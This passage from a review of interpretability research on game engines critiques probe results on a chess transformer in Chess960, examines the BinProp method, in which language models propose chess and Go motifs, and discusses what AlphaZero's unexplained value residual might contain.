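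A researcher could test whether a discovered direction accounts for part of the residual by adding its score, v · z, to the value regression. However, the network calculates its value output from the activations, so even a meaningless direction might improve the fit. The improvement would have to be larger than that from randomly chosen directions, or from candidates that failed the teachability test.

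### A chess transformer on unfamiliar starting positions

Lomasov and colleagues probed the chess transformer discussed earlier and recovered human concepts less well from its late layers than from its early ones. They conclude that better play makes the network's thinking less like a human's. They also tested the network on Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-rank pieces are shuffled before the game so that memorised openings no longer help.

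The Chess960 test used 240 positions labelled by experts rated above 2200, with 40 positions for each of six concepts. The table shows the results for the most accurate of three kinds of probe, fitted on standard chess positions.

| Concept | Accuracy on standard chess | Accuracy on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
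| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in probe accuracy as 10–20%, which overstates their results. Across all six concepts and three kinds of probe, accuracy fell by about 1 to 12 percentage points, and by less than 8 on average. The largest fall relative to the original accuracy was about 15%.

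The sample is also small. If each test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 75% would be about ±9.5 points, which is more than the average fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so some of the effect is probably real, although the comparisons aren't fully independent because the three kinds of probe used the same positions.

Lomasov and colleagues attribute the fall to memorised patterns in the network, but the probes could also explain it. They learned to classify positions from standard chess, and Chess960 positions may produce different activations, from which another probe could still recover the concept. Fitting new probes on Chess960 alone did not settle this, because 240 positions are very few for a probe with 1,024 inputs. The network also plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess, so it may represent these positions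 badly in general.

The high accuracy in early layers also needs a control. The main text reports no probes on an untrained network or with shuffled labels. A probe might do nearly as well on an untrained network, just as probes could recover piece counts from AlphaZero before it was trained.

The claim about better play also goes beyond the experiment. Lomasov and colleagues compared layers within one network, and a deeper layer is a later stage of the same calculation, not a stronger player. To test whether stronger networks are less human-like, they would have to compare networks of different strengths, or checkpoints from one training run.

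### Motifs written by language models

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, October 2026) uses a different method, called BinProp, to go beyond a fixed list of concepts. Large language models write the concepts, and a program keeps those that separate good positions from bad ones. BinProp doesn't examine the engine's internals.

Each concept, or motif, is a short Python function that returns true or false for a position. Press and Golubev collected 100,000 positions in which Stockfish puts the player to move between 1.25 and 2.5 pawns ahead, and 100,000 in which that player is behind by the same amount. A language model proposes a motif, and the program measures how much more often it is true in the winning positions than in the losing ones. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a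 gap of 56 points. A motif needs a gap of more than one point to stay on the list. If a new motif overlaps heavily with an existing one, it replaces that motif if its gap is larger and is rejected otherwise. After 100 rounds for each of eight language models, the lists held 192 motifs in total.

To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp looks for motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the weaker one. Press and Golubev tested each motif on 24 new positions: eight after the better move, eight after the weaker one, and eight after the better move followed by a mistake that loses the player's advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the language model, BinProp's average score was 29.6%, compared with 3.1% when the model simply proposed motifs for each position.

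These scores are hard to interpret on their own. A function that guessed at random for each position would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of its three group accuracies would average about 35%, which is higher than any of the average scores in chess. Real motifs do worse because neighbouring positions share most of their features, so a motif that is wrong about one position is often wrong about all eight in the group and scores zero. BinProp's advantage over direct prompting is still informative, but a score of 29.6% does not mean that the motifs explain 30% of Stockfish's preferences.

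Two further results give some independent support. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones in 60% of their choices, though the 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 71%. Press and Golubev also fitted what amounts to a small value regression, predicting Stockfish's evaluation from ten motifs with one weight each. Sets of motifs with higher scores more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better of two continuations (correlation 0.66).

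The motifs differ from a fixed list mainly because a motif can contain its own conditions, whereas a Stockfish term has one weight in every position. One of Fable 5's motifs counts the bishop pair only when material is exactly level, the player is not in check, none of that player's pieces is hanging and the king is reasonably safe. A weighted sum of material, bishop pair and king safety cannot express these conditions. Other motifs are concepts that few players would think to measure. One from the model GLM-5.2 counts material only in the block from c3 to f6, and one from Anthropic's Opus 5 compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the moved piece.

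BinProp's ideas are still built mostly from human concepts, including passed pawns, outposts, open files and pawn weaknesses. Language models learn from human writing, so BinProp is likely to recombine human concepts before it finds new ones. Press and Golubev also state that their test measures how well the ideas separate good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine uses them.

In Go, the same procedure produced motifs about territory and liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones that keep it from capture. Press and Golubev applied such motifs to the famous move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's team had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and Schut and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of knowledge unique to machines. But Press and Golubev found three existing motifs that held after move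 37 and not after three alternatives from KataGo, a strong Go engine.

This suggests that a move can surprise everyone even though people can describe its benefits in ordinary terms. But this is only one move, and a few of the 30 or more motifs from a single language model might fit it by chance.

### What the residual might contain

Human concepts leave part of AlphaZero's value output unexplained. That part could be the knowledge that makes AlphaZero superhuman, or it could be mostly tactics that a good player would also see, such as captures and short combinations, plus noise from imperfect training.

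| Test | Mostly superhuman knowledge | Mostly tactics and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Add exchange evaluation and short searches to the concepts | r² rises only a little | r² rises a lot |
| Remove positions with immediate tactics | Large, meaningful residuals remain | The remaining residuals are small or random |
| Compare residuals from separately trained networks | They largely agree | They agree on tactics and differ elsewhere |
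| Use residuals from quiet positions to predict game results | Predictions improve | Predictions barely improve |
| Ask grandmasters about positions with large residuals | They often disagree with AlphaZero, and AlphaZero is right | They agree after a short calculation |

Comparing the residuals of different networks would be the easiest way to measure noise. Suppose each residual is the sum of a part that all networks share and a part specific to one training run, with the specific parts unrelated to each other. If the residuals of two networks have a correlation of 0.8, about 80% of their variance is shared and 20% is specific to each run. McGrath and colleagues could have calculated this from the three networks they trained for their journal article.

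The existing evidence suggests that tactics account for much of the value residual, the part of the network's evaluation that human concepts don't explain. Most of a probe's largest errors in AlphaZero involved queen captures, and Leela's network looks ahead in difficult puzzles. But this evidence comes from probes and choices of moves, and no one has published a breakdown of the residual itself.

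The main evidence for superhuman knowledge is the grandmaster study and the wider variety of activations in AlphaZero's games. Both are suggestive, but neither measures how much of the value output the new concepts account for. Press and Golubev also point out that most of the activation patterns McGrath and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's later layers have no interpretation. Some of these patterns may represent unknown concepts, but a pattern can also be hard to interpret because it mixes several ordinary concepts.

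Neither hypothesis covers human concepts that are missing from the list. The six-term regression omits passed pawns and pawn structure, which every club player knows, and it cannot represent conditions such as those in the discovered motifs. Fitting the same six terms to grandmasters' evaluations would provide a baseline. If the terms explained half the variance in both the grandmasters' evaluations and AlphaZero's, the size of AlphaZero's residual would not be evidence of superhuman knowledge.

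Tactics could also make up most of the residual while the small remainder accounts for AlphaZero's strength. Suppose captures that the regression misses change the value by 0.95 in 3% of positions, and superhuman judgement changes it by 0.05 in every position. The captures add 0.03 × 0.95², or about 0.027, to the average squared residual, while the judgement adds 0.05², or 0.0025, less than a tenth as much. But every good player sees the captures, whereas a small advantage in judgement on every move could decide many games. The share of variance a concept explains is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributes to playing strength.

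### Should the fit get worse as the engine improves?

If AlphaZero first learns what people know and then goes beyond it, a fixed list of human concepts might fit well in the middle of training and worse by the end. An invented example shows how this could happen by dividing the variance of the value output into three unrelated parts.

| Stage of training | Listed concepts | Noise | Everything else | r² |
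|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Early | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Late | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The fit worsens at the end of training even though the network uses the six listed concepts more than before. The unexplained part of its evaluation could come from superhuman knowledge, better detection of captures, or pawn structure, and r² would fall by the same amount in each case. The fall could also begin long before the network surpasses human players, since strong human players use far more than six concepts.

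If noise makes up most of the residual in the middle of training, r² should rise as the noise shrinks. It should not fall to zero, because material and king safety help predict who wins. As the value output becomes more accurate, r² should approach the share of variance that the list of human concepts would explain in perfectly accurate values. Researchers could estimate that share in solved Hex positions, but not in most chess positions.

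A worsening fit would be better evidence of superhuman knowledge if it continued in quiet positions after researchers added pawn structure, passed pawns and exchange evaluation to the list of human concepts. It should also continue after the network, playing without search, becomes stronger than the best human players. The residuals would also have to predict game results, because new mistakes by the network could worsen the fit too.
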